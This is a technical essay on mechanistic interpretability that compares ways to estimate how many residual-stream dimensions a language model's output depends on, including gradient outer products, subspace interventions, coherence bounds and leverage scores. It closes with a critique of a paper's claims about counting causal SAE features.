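For example, let J have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The probe u = (1, 1) gives g = (2, 1), and u = (1, −1) gives g = (0, −1). Reversing the sign of u doesn't change the outer product of g with itself, so these two probes cover all four with entries ±1. Their outer products average to a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which equals JᵀJ.

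The participation ratio doesn't even require storing the matrix, because the pairwise method for activations works here too. For two independent samples g and g′,

participation ratio = E[‖g‖²‖g′‖²] / E[(g · g′)²]

In practice, one averages the numerator and denominator over all pairs of samples from different prompts. G is not centred, so there is no unknown mean to cancel.

Probing the logits at every position at once, with independent random signs, gives one sample per token from a single backward pass. Each sample measures the effect on the logits at that token and all later tokens, but samples from the same prompt are not independent.

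A different choice of u gives a matrix closer to what most people mean by an effect on the output. G treats all 256,000 logits equally, including those of tokens with almost no chance of appearing, and it counts a uniform shift of all the logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. To correct for both, draw a token from the model's own predicted distribution p and take the gradient of its log-probability. The average outer product is then

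E[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J]

If M is this matrix and δ is a small movement of the stream, ½δᵀMδ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Estimating M still requires one backward pass per sample, and M has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, as before.

### What 200 prompts can establish

An average of N outer products has rank at most N. With one probe for each of 200 prompts, the estimated G has at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues, so its effective rank can't exceed 200, whatever the true value is. Using more probes per prompt, or exact Jacobians, removes this limit, but the result still describes only those 200 prompts.

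The limit also applies to attribution patching because it takes one gradient per prompt. An attribution score depends on a decoder direction only through its inner products with those gradients. In Gemma-2-2B, at least 2,104 dimensions are perpendicular to all 200 gradients, and the part of a decoder direction in those dimensions has no effect on any score. The fitted plateau of 1,990 therefore can't be a measurement of 1,990 sensitive dimensions. Sarkar and Deka conclude from the plateau that the model uses most of its dimensions causally on generic text, although they introduce the concept by saying that perturbations in most directions leave the output unchanged.

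The participation ratio is easier to estimate than the rank. If the 200 vectors had similar lengths and were spread evenly across all 2,304 dimensions, their 19,900 pairs would give the ratio with a standard error of about 1 percent. If ten of the vectors were ten times as long as the rest, about two thirds of the numerator would come from the 45 pairs among those ten, and the estimate would be much less reliable. Estimating the full spectrum takes thousands of independent samples, because small eigenvalues hardly affect the pairwise products.

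### Active subspaces and gradient outer products

Engineers have long used the same matrix to simplify computationally demanding simulations with many input parameters. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) takes a function f with one output and averages the outer product of its gradient with itself. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the "active subspace", the directions in which f changes most on average. Computing this matrix for each logit and adding the results gives G. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) traces the matrix to Samarov's work on regression and the term "active subspace" to a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) extends the method to functions with several outputs.

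*Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends choosing the dimension by cutting the eigenvalue spectrum at its largest gap, and warns that not every function has an active subspace. When one exists, the discarded eigenvalues bound the mean squared error of approximating f from the active directions alone. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, combine random-matrix theory with a bootstrap to determine how many gradient samples are needed to estimate the eigenvalues and subspaces. A study of G could use the same bootstrap, resampling whole prompts.

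Machine-learning researchers call this matrix the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses its eigenvectors as concept vectors, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) writes it in terms of Jacobians. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) computes it from gradients of the next-token loss with respect to a language model's layer activations. That loss uses the token that actually comes next in the text, so this version measures how sensitive the loss is to the activations, rather than how sensitive the whole prediction is.

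### The local interaction basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, used both variance and sensitivity to remove directions that a network doesn't use. They applied PCA to a layer's activations, dropped directions with almost no variance, and rescaled the rest to equal variance. They then computed the SVD of the stacked Jacobians for many inputs and dropped directions with almost no effect on the next layer. Rescaling before differentiating is equivalent to weighting the Jacobian by Σ^½, so the squared singular values rank directions by how much their typical variation affects the next layer.

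*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes an earlier version that is closer to G because it uses gradients to the final layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found that both versions gave similar results and chose the local one because it needed less compute. They also used random probes. For GPT-2, the Jacobian step took about 24 GPU-hours on 512,000 tokens.

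The local interaction basis worked on small networks. In the middle layer of five networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, it kept three directions that appeared irrelevant to later computation, while PCA kept around 14. In GPT-2, its directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their assumption of no more features than dimensions is wrong for language models. This failure concerns the choice of axes within a subspace, which can contain everything the output depends on even if no basis for it is interpretable.

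### Jacobians composed through Llama

The closest published measurement of causal dimensionality comes from Fernando and Guitchounts, who multiplied the layer Jacobians to trace how a small change at one layer affects the end of the model. They calculated the effective rank of the product, J, from its normalised squared singular values, which gives the same measure as the effective rank of JᵀJ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was 6.7 starting from the first layer and about 436 for the last layer alone. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it, so the model learns to concentrate its sensitivity in fewer directions.

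Even 436 is only 11 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, compared with the 86 percent that Sarkar and Deka estimate for Gemma-2-2B. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the product ends at the final residual stream instead of the logits and leaves out context. More importantly, G pools many inputs. If the model responded to a single direction on each of 100 prompts, and these directions were perpendicular, every J would have rank 1 and G would have rank 100.

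An effective rank of 6.7 means that the squared sensitivity is as concentrated as if about seven of the 4,096 input directions shared it equally. The other directions may still have a real effect, so the effective rank doesn't imply Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that only about seven survive to the end.

### Sensitivity within a feature span

To measure how many dimensions of a feature span affect the output, let Q again be an orthonormal basis of that span, with r columns. Movement within the span has the Jacobian JQ, so the restricted matrix is

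QᵀGQ

Like that of the projected covariance, its effective rank is at most r and doesn't depend on the choice of basis. With random probes, one replaces each sample g with Qᵀg. For Sarkar and Deka's 328 features, the effective rank could be anywhere from 1 to 328.

A report of this number should also give the share of total sensitivity inside the span, tr(QᵀGQ)/tr(G). A random 328-dimensional subspace would contain about 14 percent on average. If the causal features' span contained much more, the attribution scores would have found a part of the residual stream to which the output is especially sensitive. If it contained about 14 percent, the scores would mainly reflect how often and how strongly the features fire.

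### Removing and keeping k dimensions

A gradient describes the effect of infinitesimal changes to the activation. To test larger changes, a researcher can replace part of the activation and rerun the model. Let P be the projection onto a k-dimensional subspace and h̄ the average activation.

Removing the subspace: h → h − P(h − h̄)

Keeping only the subspace: h → h̄ + P(h − h̄)

The researcher then raises k until the effect levels off. The eigenvectors of G or of the weighted matrix give a natural order for adding directions. Wang and colleagues tested how many singular directions of Llama's attention output would recover the lost performance, ordering them by variance. Ordering them by sensitivity might have recovered it with fewer.

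Removal and keeping can give different dimensions. Suppose a model stores the same fact along two perpendicular directions, and later layers can read it from either. Keeping one direction is enough to preserve the output, but removing directions changes it only when both are gone. The dimension also depends on which output is measured, since a subspace that determines whether the next word is a month may not determine which month it is.

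### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the subspace instead of ordering directions in advance. The researcher chooses a variable, such as the name a sentence refers to, and collects pairs of inputs that differ in it. For each pair, the method rotates both activations, copies the first k rotated coordinates from one run into the other, and runs the rest of the model. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the model, until the output matches the answer the changed variable should produce. Repeating the search for several values of k shows how many dimensions are enough to change the output this way.

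*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did this for the correctness of answers in five models from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B. The effect peaked at one to five dimensions, and in four models it was weaker at 32. The paper argues that DAS bounds the dimension, unlike steering and erasure experiments. It is reasonable to treat the DAS result as an upper bound for one variable at one layer. The decline at 32 dimensions is less informative. A 32-dimensional subspace could contain the best smaller one plus directions that do almost nothing, so the decline may come from how the rotation was trained.

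In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised the more basic objection that patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In a small example network, the hidden vector is (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals x. Only the third coordinate contributes to this output. The first varies but has no effect on it, and the second is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

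Suppose the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) in a run with x = 1 is replaced with the same component from a run with x = 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5, as if this direction encoded the variable. But the difference between the runs comes from the inert first coordinate, and it affects the output through the dormant second coordinate. The patched subspace has the right dimension, 1, but it is the wrong subspace. Makelov and colleagues found patches of this kind in GPT-2, and tested for them by removing the inert part of the learned direction and checking whether the effect disappeared.

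Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition also rules out explanations that most researchers would accept. A distributed representation can ordinarily have some components that later layers ignore, so even a good explanation can fail when a direction is split this way. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Despite this disagreement, the toy network still shows that a successful patch establishes only that a subspace can control an output. Showing that the model normally uses the subspace requires further evidence, and a first step is to check each direction in it for both natural variance and sensitivity.

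### Removing months and weekdays in Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi tested subspaces that their grouped SAE had learned at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. They used 192 month prompts and 112 weekday prompts, each of which repeated a sentence and stopped just before the month or weekday name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They removed an eight-dimensional subspace at the first occurrence of the name and measured the total probability that the model gave to all month names, or all weekday names, as the next word.

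| Intervention | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the selected subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove the next-best subspace for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Remove the other concept's subspace | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Remove a random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subtract a random vector as long as the removed part | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The last control is the most useful. A random eight-dimensional subspace holds only about 0.2 percent of a vector's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. Matching the length of the removed part shows that the drop depends on the direction of that part and not just its size.

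The removal eliminated only part of the name's effect. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the name with an unrelated noun, the probabilities were 5.6 percent for months and 5.0 percent for weekdays, so the removal closed a little over half of the gap in both cases. The rest of the effect may lie in other directions at layer 8, or information about the name may have reached the final token in an earlier layer, before the intervention.

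The group size was fixed at eight, so these results don't establish that months or weekdays take up eight dimensions. One or two directions might account for most of the drop. The outcome also adds up all twelve months, so it can't show whether the ring that distinguishes them is necessary. In a companion test, adding a single vector raised the probability of month names from 5.6 to 78.7 percent, so one direction is enough to make the model favor months in general. Removing one direction, then two, and so on up to eight, while scoring the correct month separately, would give one dimension for predicting any month and another for predicting the correct one.

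### Prediction directions in ScopeSAE

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of directions, but chose them separately for each token. For each token in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, their SAE selects the layer whose activation matters most to the next-token prediction. Replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss by about 0.20. To find out why, they split the part the SAE failed to reconstruct into a component inside a small "prediction subspace" and a component outside it, and added each back to the reconstruction.

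With k = 1, the subspace is spanned by the gradient of the correct next token's log-probability. For larger k, it also includes the logit gradients of the model's most probable next tokens, and the directions are made perpendicular. The table shows the change in loss.

| Directions per token | Add back the part inside | Add back the part outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.111 | +0.330 |
| 2 | −0.113 | +0.338 |
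| 4 | −0.128 | +0.351 |

One direction gives 87 percent of the improvement that four give. But the directions change from token to token and could together span all 2,048 dimensions of the stream, so the causal dimensionality of a layer could be large even if one direction were enough for each token.

The right-hand column is more surprising, because adding back the part outside the subspace raised the loss by 0.33, three times the effect along the gradient. That part is perpendicular to the gradient, so a linear approximation at the original activation predicts no change in that token's loss. Curvature can cause this increase because the outside part is far larger than an infinitesimal step. Changes at one token also affect predictions at later tokens, and the gradient of the token's own prediction leaves out those effects.

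### Local gradients and finite interventions

Gradients can miss large effects when part of a network is saturated. If the output is tanh(5h) and h is 3, the gradient is almost zero, but setting h to 0 changes the output from about 1 to 0. Averaging gradients over inputs helps only if some inputs fall on the steep part of the curve. A gradient can also be large in a direction where the activations vary too little to change the output much.

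Interventions measure actual changes in the output, but only for the subspace, intervention size and outcome that the researcher chose. They can also create activations that the model never produces on its own, as in the dormant-pathway example. G covers every direction at once and does not require the researcher to choose a subspace, so it is better suited to finding a candidate dimension, which interventions can then test.

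A test of this kind would estimate the weighted matrix on one set of documents. On another set, it would keep only the part of the activations that lies along the matrix's top k eigenvectors, and record the KL divergence from the original predictions as k rises. Random subspaces and the top k principal components would serve as comparisons. If the divergence levelled off near the k at which the eigenvalues became small, the linear approximation would be adequate and k would be a reasonable estimate of the dimension. If removing the remaining directions still changed the predictions, as in ScopeSAE, the output would depend on more dimensions than the local spectrum indicates.

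## When a feature count is bounded by the residual-stream dimension

A span, a covariance matrix and the matrix G all describe subspaces of the residual stream, so none of them can have a rank above d. The number of features that pass a test can exceed d unless the features' decoder directions meet some further condition or the counting method rejects features that add nothing to the span.

### Linearly independent directions

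If n decoder directions are linearly independent, their rank is n. No set of vectors in d dimensions has a rank above d, so n is at most d.

If an SAE has more than d features, they can't all be linearly independent. Neither can the 28,801 causal features that Sarkar and Deka counted in the widest unmatched SAE. The 1,427 features from the widest matched SAE are almost certainly independent, because small training errors would break any exact dependence among them. But errors can make a set independent only if it already has at most d members, so exact linear independence doesn't explain why the count is below d.

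### Coherence and the Welch bound

The coherence μ of a set of directions is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them. If n directions have a coherence below 1/(n − 1), they are independent. To prove this, suppose that some weighted sum of the unit vectors w₁ to w_n is zero, and let c_k be the weight with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with w_k gives

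c_k = −Σ c_j (w_j · w_k), summed over all j other than k

The right-hand side has n − 1 terms, each at most μ|c_k| in absolute value. So |c_k| is at most (n − 1)μ|c_k|, which is less than |c_k| unless every weight is zero. *Lower bounds on maximal determinants of binary matrices via the probabilistic method* (2014) contains a quantitative version, which shows that a Gram matrix has a determinant of at least (1 − (n − 1)μ)(1 + μ)^(n − 1). This is positive under the same condition.

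The limit of 1/(n − 1) can't be raised. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, and their pairwise cosines are −1/2, equal in magnitude to the limit for n = 3. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) assigns these directions to red, green and blue. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) then have the same position in the plane.

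A wide dictionary can't have a very low coherence. Its Gram matrix has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to n, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. The same sum equals the sum of the squared cosines, which is at most n + n(n − 1)μ². Combining the two gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that only an equiangular tight frame reaches the bound. In such a frame, every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine, and the directions' squared components along an axis add up to the same total for every axis of the space.

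For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the bound is 0.0193. Even if training reached this bound, low coherence would guarantee independence only for sets of up to 52 features, because 1/51 is above 0.0193 and 1/52 is below it. With a million features, the limit would be 49.

Trained SAEs contain features whose directions are far from orthogonal. The clusters in Mistral-7B had cosines of 0.5 or more, and the paired dense features in Gemma-2-2B have nearly opposite directions. Once the coherence (the largest absolute cosine between any two features) reaches 0.5, the coherence bound guarantees linear independence only for pairs of features.

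A selected set could have a lower coherence than its dictionary, but for 1,427 features it would have to be below 0.0007 for the coherence test to establish linear independence. Among 1,427 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is typically about 0.1, although the directions are independent with probability one. The test therefore can't confirm the independence of many sets that are independent, whereas computing the rank is easy and conclusive.

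### Removing near-duplicates

When several features clear a threshold along the same direction, removing near-duplicates may not bring the count down to the dimension of the subspace they span, because features can be redundant as a group even when no two are alike. For example, the twelve evenly spaced month directions lie in a two-dimensional plane. Discarding any direction whose absolute cosine with one already kept is above 0.9 removes one month from each opposite pair and leaves six features. Lowering the limit to 0.6 still leaves three.

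The fact that the participation ratio can't exceed the rank shows how strict the limit has to be. If every absolute cosine is at most ε, the participation ratio of n directions is at least n/(1 + (n − 1)ε²), so this number can't exceed d. *Some upper and lower bounds on PSD-rank* (2014) states the inequality as a lower bound on rank. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, give it as a limit on n:

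n ≤ d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²), if ε < 1/√d

For Gemma-2-2B, 1/√d is 1/48, or about 0.021.

| Largest absolute cosine allowed | Upper limit on the number of features |
|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 2,304 |
| 0.001 | 2,309 |
| 0.005 | 2,444 |
| 0.01 | 2,993 |
| 0.02 | 29,376 |
| 1/48 or more | none from this inequality |

The inequality limits the count to d only when cosines are below 1/d, which is 0.00043 for d = 2,304. Deduplication at that threshold would be useless in practice, because fewer than 2 percent of random pairs in 2,304 dimensions are that close to perpendicular. It would typically keep only three of 16,384 random directions, even though those directions span the whole space.

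A looser limit on absolute cosine lets many more features remain. Suppose a set of directions in 2,304 dimensions has no pair with an absolute cosine above 0.1, and no direction can be added without breaking that limit. Every possible direction then has an absolute cosine above 0.1 with at least one member of the set. The directions that close to any one member cover only about 1.5 millionths of the sphere, so the set must have more than 600,000 members. Removing near-duplicates at 0.1 could therefore leave hundreds of thousands of features, even though that limit is far stricter than the 0.99 suggested earlier for removing copies.

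Training can produce such crowded arrangements in small networks. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the number of strongly represented features under strong superposition was much larger than the width but stayed below a limit of around half the width squared. For a width of 2,304, that limit would be about 2.65 million.

### Accepting only new dimensions

A count can't exceed d if it includes a feature only when that feature adds a dimension. One procedure, starting from decoder directions of length one, is:

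1. Accept any one direction.
2. For every remaining direction, compute the part perpendicular to the span of those already accepted.
3. Accept the direction whose perpendicular part is longest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the longest perpendicular part is below a chosen tolerance.

QR decomposition with column pivoting, which numerical libraries provide, accepts directions one at a time. Each accepted direction lies outside the span of the earlier ones, so the accepted set is independent. For the twelve months, the procedure accepts January, then April or October, and then stops because the other months have no part perpendicular to those two. If each month's direction has a random error of length 0.1, the perpendicular parts are about 0.14 long, so a tolerance of 0.2 still gives two directions.

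Unlike the SVD, this method returns features, which an analyst can inspect, but the choice among them is partly arbitrary. Any two months that aren't opposite span the same plane, so a rejected feature may affect the output as much as an accepted one. An analyst could instead go through the features in order of attribution score to see how many dimensions the highest-scoring ones add.

The order in which directions are counted can change the total when the tolerance is above zero. Suppose three directions lie in a plane at −10, 0 and 10 degrees, and the tolerance is 0.2. If the middle one is counted first, the other two have perpendicular parts of 0.17, so the total is one. If an outer one is counted first, the other outer one has a perpendicular part of 0.34, so the total is two. The singular values don't depend on the order, so they are worth reporting as well.

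The number of eigenvalues above a threshold also can't exceed d. The covariance of the activations, the matrix G and the matrix WWᵀ, where W has the decoder directions as columns, are all d-by-d, so each has d eigenvalues. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call WWᵀ the frame operator and point out that reordering the features leaves it unchanged. A duplicate feature increases an existing direction's contribution to WWᵀ but doesn't add a non-zero eigenvalue.

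### Leverage scores

It is also possible to keep every feature and give each one a fraction of a dimension. The leverage score of feature i is

ℓ_i = w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺w_i

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on its span and is zero elsewhere. The scores add up to the trace of (WWᵀ)⁺WWᵀ. This product is the projection onto the span of the directions, and the trace of a projection is the dimension it projects onto. The total is therefore exactly the rank. For the twelve months, WWᵀ multiplies every vector in the plane by 6, so each month scores one sixth and the total is 2.

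A feature scores 1 if and only if its direction lies outside the span of all the others. This makes leverage scores as sensitive to training errors as the exact rank is. If each month has an independent error, however small, all twelve score 1. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) proposes the same quantity as one definition of a feature's capacity and notes that it is less continuous than the paper's main definition. Replacing (WWᵀ)⁺ with the inverse of WWᵀ + cI reduces this sensitivity, because an eigenvalue λ then contributes λ/(λ + c) to the total instead of 1. For months with errors of length 0.1 and c = 0.5, the total is 2.04.

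Leverage scores used to find the rank of the selected features' span should be computed from those features alone. Scores computed from a whole dictionary of 1,048,576 features that spans 2,304 dimensions total only about 3 for 1,427 features with average scores, even though those features could span 1,427 dimensions.

### The dimensionality of a feature in Toy Models of Superposition

Elhage and colleagues defined a related fraction for their small networks, with w_i as the weight vector for feature i and ŵ_i as the same vector scaled to length one:

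D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σⱼ (ŵ_i · wⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much the features share its direction. An isolated feature has a dimensionality of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2, and each feature in a pentagon has 2/5, so the pentagon's five features sum to 2.

Elhage and colleagues observed that the dimensionalities seemed to add up to the width of the hidden layer when the network packed its features efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total never exceeds the rank. Ivanov and colleagues give a shorter proof using leverage scores. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by ‖w_i‖² gives

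D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / (w_iᵀWWᵀw_i)

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀWWᵀw_i)(w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺w_i)

Dividing by the first factor on the right shows that the dimensionality D_i is at most the leverage score ℓ_i. The leverage scores sum to the rank, so the dimensionalities sum to at most the rank. The two sums are equal only when the features divide into mutually perpendicular groups, each covering its own subspace evenly. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks on 1,024 features, with widths from 16 to 512, and the total dimensionality was close to the width in all of them. SAEs have a different training objective, so their totals could be lower.

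| Set of directions | Features | Total leverage | Total dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine copies and one perpendicular direction | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Two directions 60 degrees apart | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Two directions with a cosine of 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Twelve months with errors of length 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 2.03 |

The dimensionality total is much less sensitive to errors, but it undercounts directions that are independent but not perpendicular. For directions of length one, it always lies between the participation ratio and the rank. For 1,427 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, it is about 881, the same as their participation ratio.

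Neither fraction measures an effect on the output. Scherlis and colleagues show that, if the underlying features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, D_i is the squared correlation between a feature's value and a simple linear readout of it. A feature can be readable in this way even if later layers don't use it.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit of SAE features, omits the unit vector from the formula's denominator, printing it as Σⱼ (w_i · wⱼ)². Bal then warns of a blind spot, but it comes from this altered formula. With the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), the altered formula gives the negligible third feature a score of 1.0, while the original gives it 2 × 10⁻¹². The altered scores total 3 in a two-dimensional space, where the original scores can't total more than 2.

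The omission also affects one of Bal's findings. A network with 160 features in 20 dimensions gave scores of about 0.08, below Bal's cutoff of 0.1 for features that might not be represented, although the features had an average squared length of about 1.40. Bal calls this a separate regime, "diffuse sharing". If the code used the printed formula, as the unit test for the third column suggests, the correct value is about 0.08 × 1.40, or 0.11. That is above the cutoff and close to 0.125, the value each feature would have if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions equally.

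The two formulas agree when the decoder directions have length one, but differ if an analyst first scales the directions by activation or attribution score. For two perpendicular vectors, each with a squared length of one half, the correct total is 2, but the formula without the unit vector gives 4.

### One token and many tokens

A TopK autoencoder with k = 64 activates far fewer than d features on each token, but it can activate more than d over a corpus. If no two tokens shared an active feature, 37 tokens would activate 2,368 features, more than the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe superposition as a case where there are far fewer active features than dimensions, and far fewer dimensions than total features.

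The dimension d does limit how many features can be identified when they are active together. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of any k dictionary directions, with positive or negative weights, and we must be able to recover the directions and their weights from the sum. Every set of 2k directions must then be linearly independent. Otherwise, some weighted sum of 2k directions would be zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side would give two different combinations of k features with the same sum. So 2k can't exceed d, which gives a maximum of 1,152 active features for Gemma-2-2B. SAE activations are never negative, which relaxes this requirement. In the colour example, the plane can represent any mixture of up to two colours without ambiguity, even though its three directions are linearly dependent.

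Practical readouts need more dimensions for the same number of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a readout that takes the inner product with each direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU. For well-spread dictionaries of n features, it can identify almost every random set of active features up to a size on the order of d/log n. For equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions, it can identify every set up to a size on the order of √d. These limits apply to the features active in a single activation, and the total number of features n can be far larger than d.

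Causal counts combine features from many prompts, so a limit on each prompt's count doesn't limit the total to d. Sarkar and Deka's settings indicate that their scores come only from the last token of each of their 200 prompts. If so, a count of 28,801 requires an average of at least 144 active features per prompt. Each prompt could have far fewer than d = 2,304 active features, even though the combined count is 12.5 times d.

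### Proposition 3.7

Sarkar and Deka's main theoretical argument for linking the causal count to a dimension is their Proposition 3.7. According to the proposition, as the SAE gets wider, the count converges to the number of eigenvalues of G above some threshold. That number is at most d, so the count would also end up at or below d. They make three assumptions:

1. The decoder directions eventually span every direction to which the output is sensitive.
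2. Attribution patching ranks features correctly by their causal influence.
3. Every feature fires with positive probability.

According to the proof sketch, each causal direction eventually has a decoder direction whose feature exceeds ε, while directions with no effect do not. At best, this shows that the SAE has at least one counted feature per causal direction. The proposition also requires at most one, but the assumptions don't rule out duplicates.

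For example, suppose the output depends on only one direction, so G has one non-zero eigenvalue. Suppose also that an SAE with m features has 2,304 that are perpendicular to each other, one of which lies along the causal direction. The remaining features are copies of that one, and each copy scores 2ε. All three assumptions hold. The causal count is m − 2,303, which grows without limit as m increases, but the number of non-zero eigenvalues stays at 1.

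A real SAE can't keep adding copies at full strength, because together they would reconstruct too much. If the copies instead share a fixed total of 12ε equally, each gets less than ε once there are more than twelve, so the count converges to 0 instead of 1. The assumptions still hold, because the features along the causal direction still rank above all the others.

Assuming that no features are duplicates would not repair the proposition. Suppose 16,384 equally active features point in random directions. No two are alike, but each has a small component along the causal direction and therefore a non-zero score. With a threshold at half the root-mean-square score, about 10,100 of them (62 percent) would count as causal. The proposition would hold if one feature lay along each relevant eigenvector, with a score that exceeded ε whenever the eigenvalue exceeded its threshold, and every other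 feature scored below ε. Sarkar and Deka give no reason to expect training to produce this arrangement.

The assumptions also fit the data poorly. The narrowest SAE has seven times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so it probably spans the whole stream. In that case the first assumption holds at every width in the sweep and can't explain why the count rises more than fourfold. Sarkar and Deka reject the counts from the unmatched SAEs because L0 changes with width, but L0 appears in none of the three assumptions, so the proposition as stated applies equally to the SAEs that gave a count of 28,801.

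The earlier example of one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of 1 contradicts their further claim that the number of eigenvalues above the threshold is at most the effective rank when the eigenvalues are uneven. The claim can also fail when the eigenvalues are less uneven. With one eigenvalue of 1 and 99 of 0.1, all 100 exceed a threshold of 0.05, but the effective rank is about 88. Only one exceeds a threshold of 0.5, which satisfies the inequality. In general, if the threshold is below the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, the count equals the rank, which exceeds the effective rank whenever the non-zero eigenvalues are unequal. Whether the inequality holds therefore depends on the threshold, which the proposition doesn't specify.

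### Counts that stay below d

The counts from Sarkar and Deka's seven matched SAEs are all below the residual-stream dimension of 2,304, but this follows from their choice of threshold. If they had set it so that 15 percent of the features in the narrowest SAE passed instead of 2 percent, that SAE's count would have been 2,458.

The paper's threshold test produced counts above d with the matched SAEs. At 0.3ε, the count grew 12.26-fold from the narrowest SAE to the widest. Lowering the threshold can't reduce the count, so the narrowest SAE had at least 328 causal features at 0.3ε, and the widest had at least 4,000. At 0.1ε, the count grew 21.42-fold, so the widest SAE had at least 7,000. Both sweeps used the same SAEs as the sweep that gave 1,427, so matching L0 did not keep the count below d.

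The rank of the selected decoder directions can't exceed the residual-stream dimension d, whatever the dictionary, encoder or threshold. The causal count has no such limit, since it exceeded d (2,304) when Sarkar and Deka used wide unmatched SAEs, when they lowered the threshold, and when they replaced the encoder with a random one while leaving all the decoder directions unchanged. Even a count below d doesn't show that the features are independent, because their directions could have any rank up to that count.
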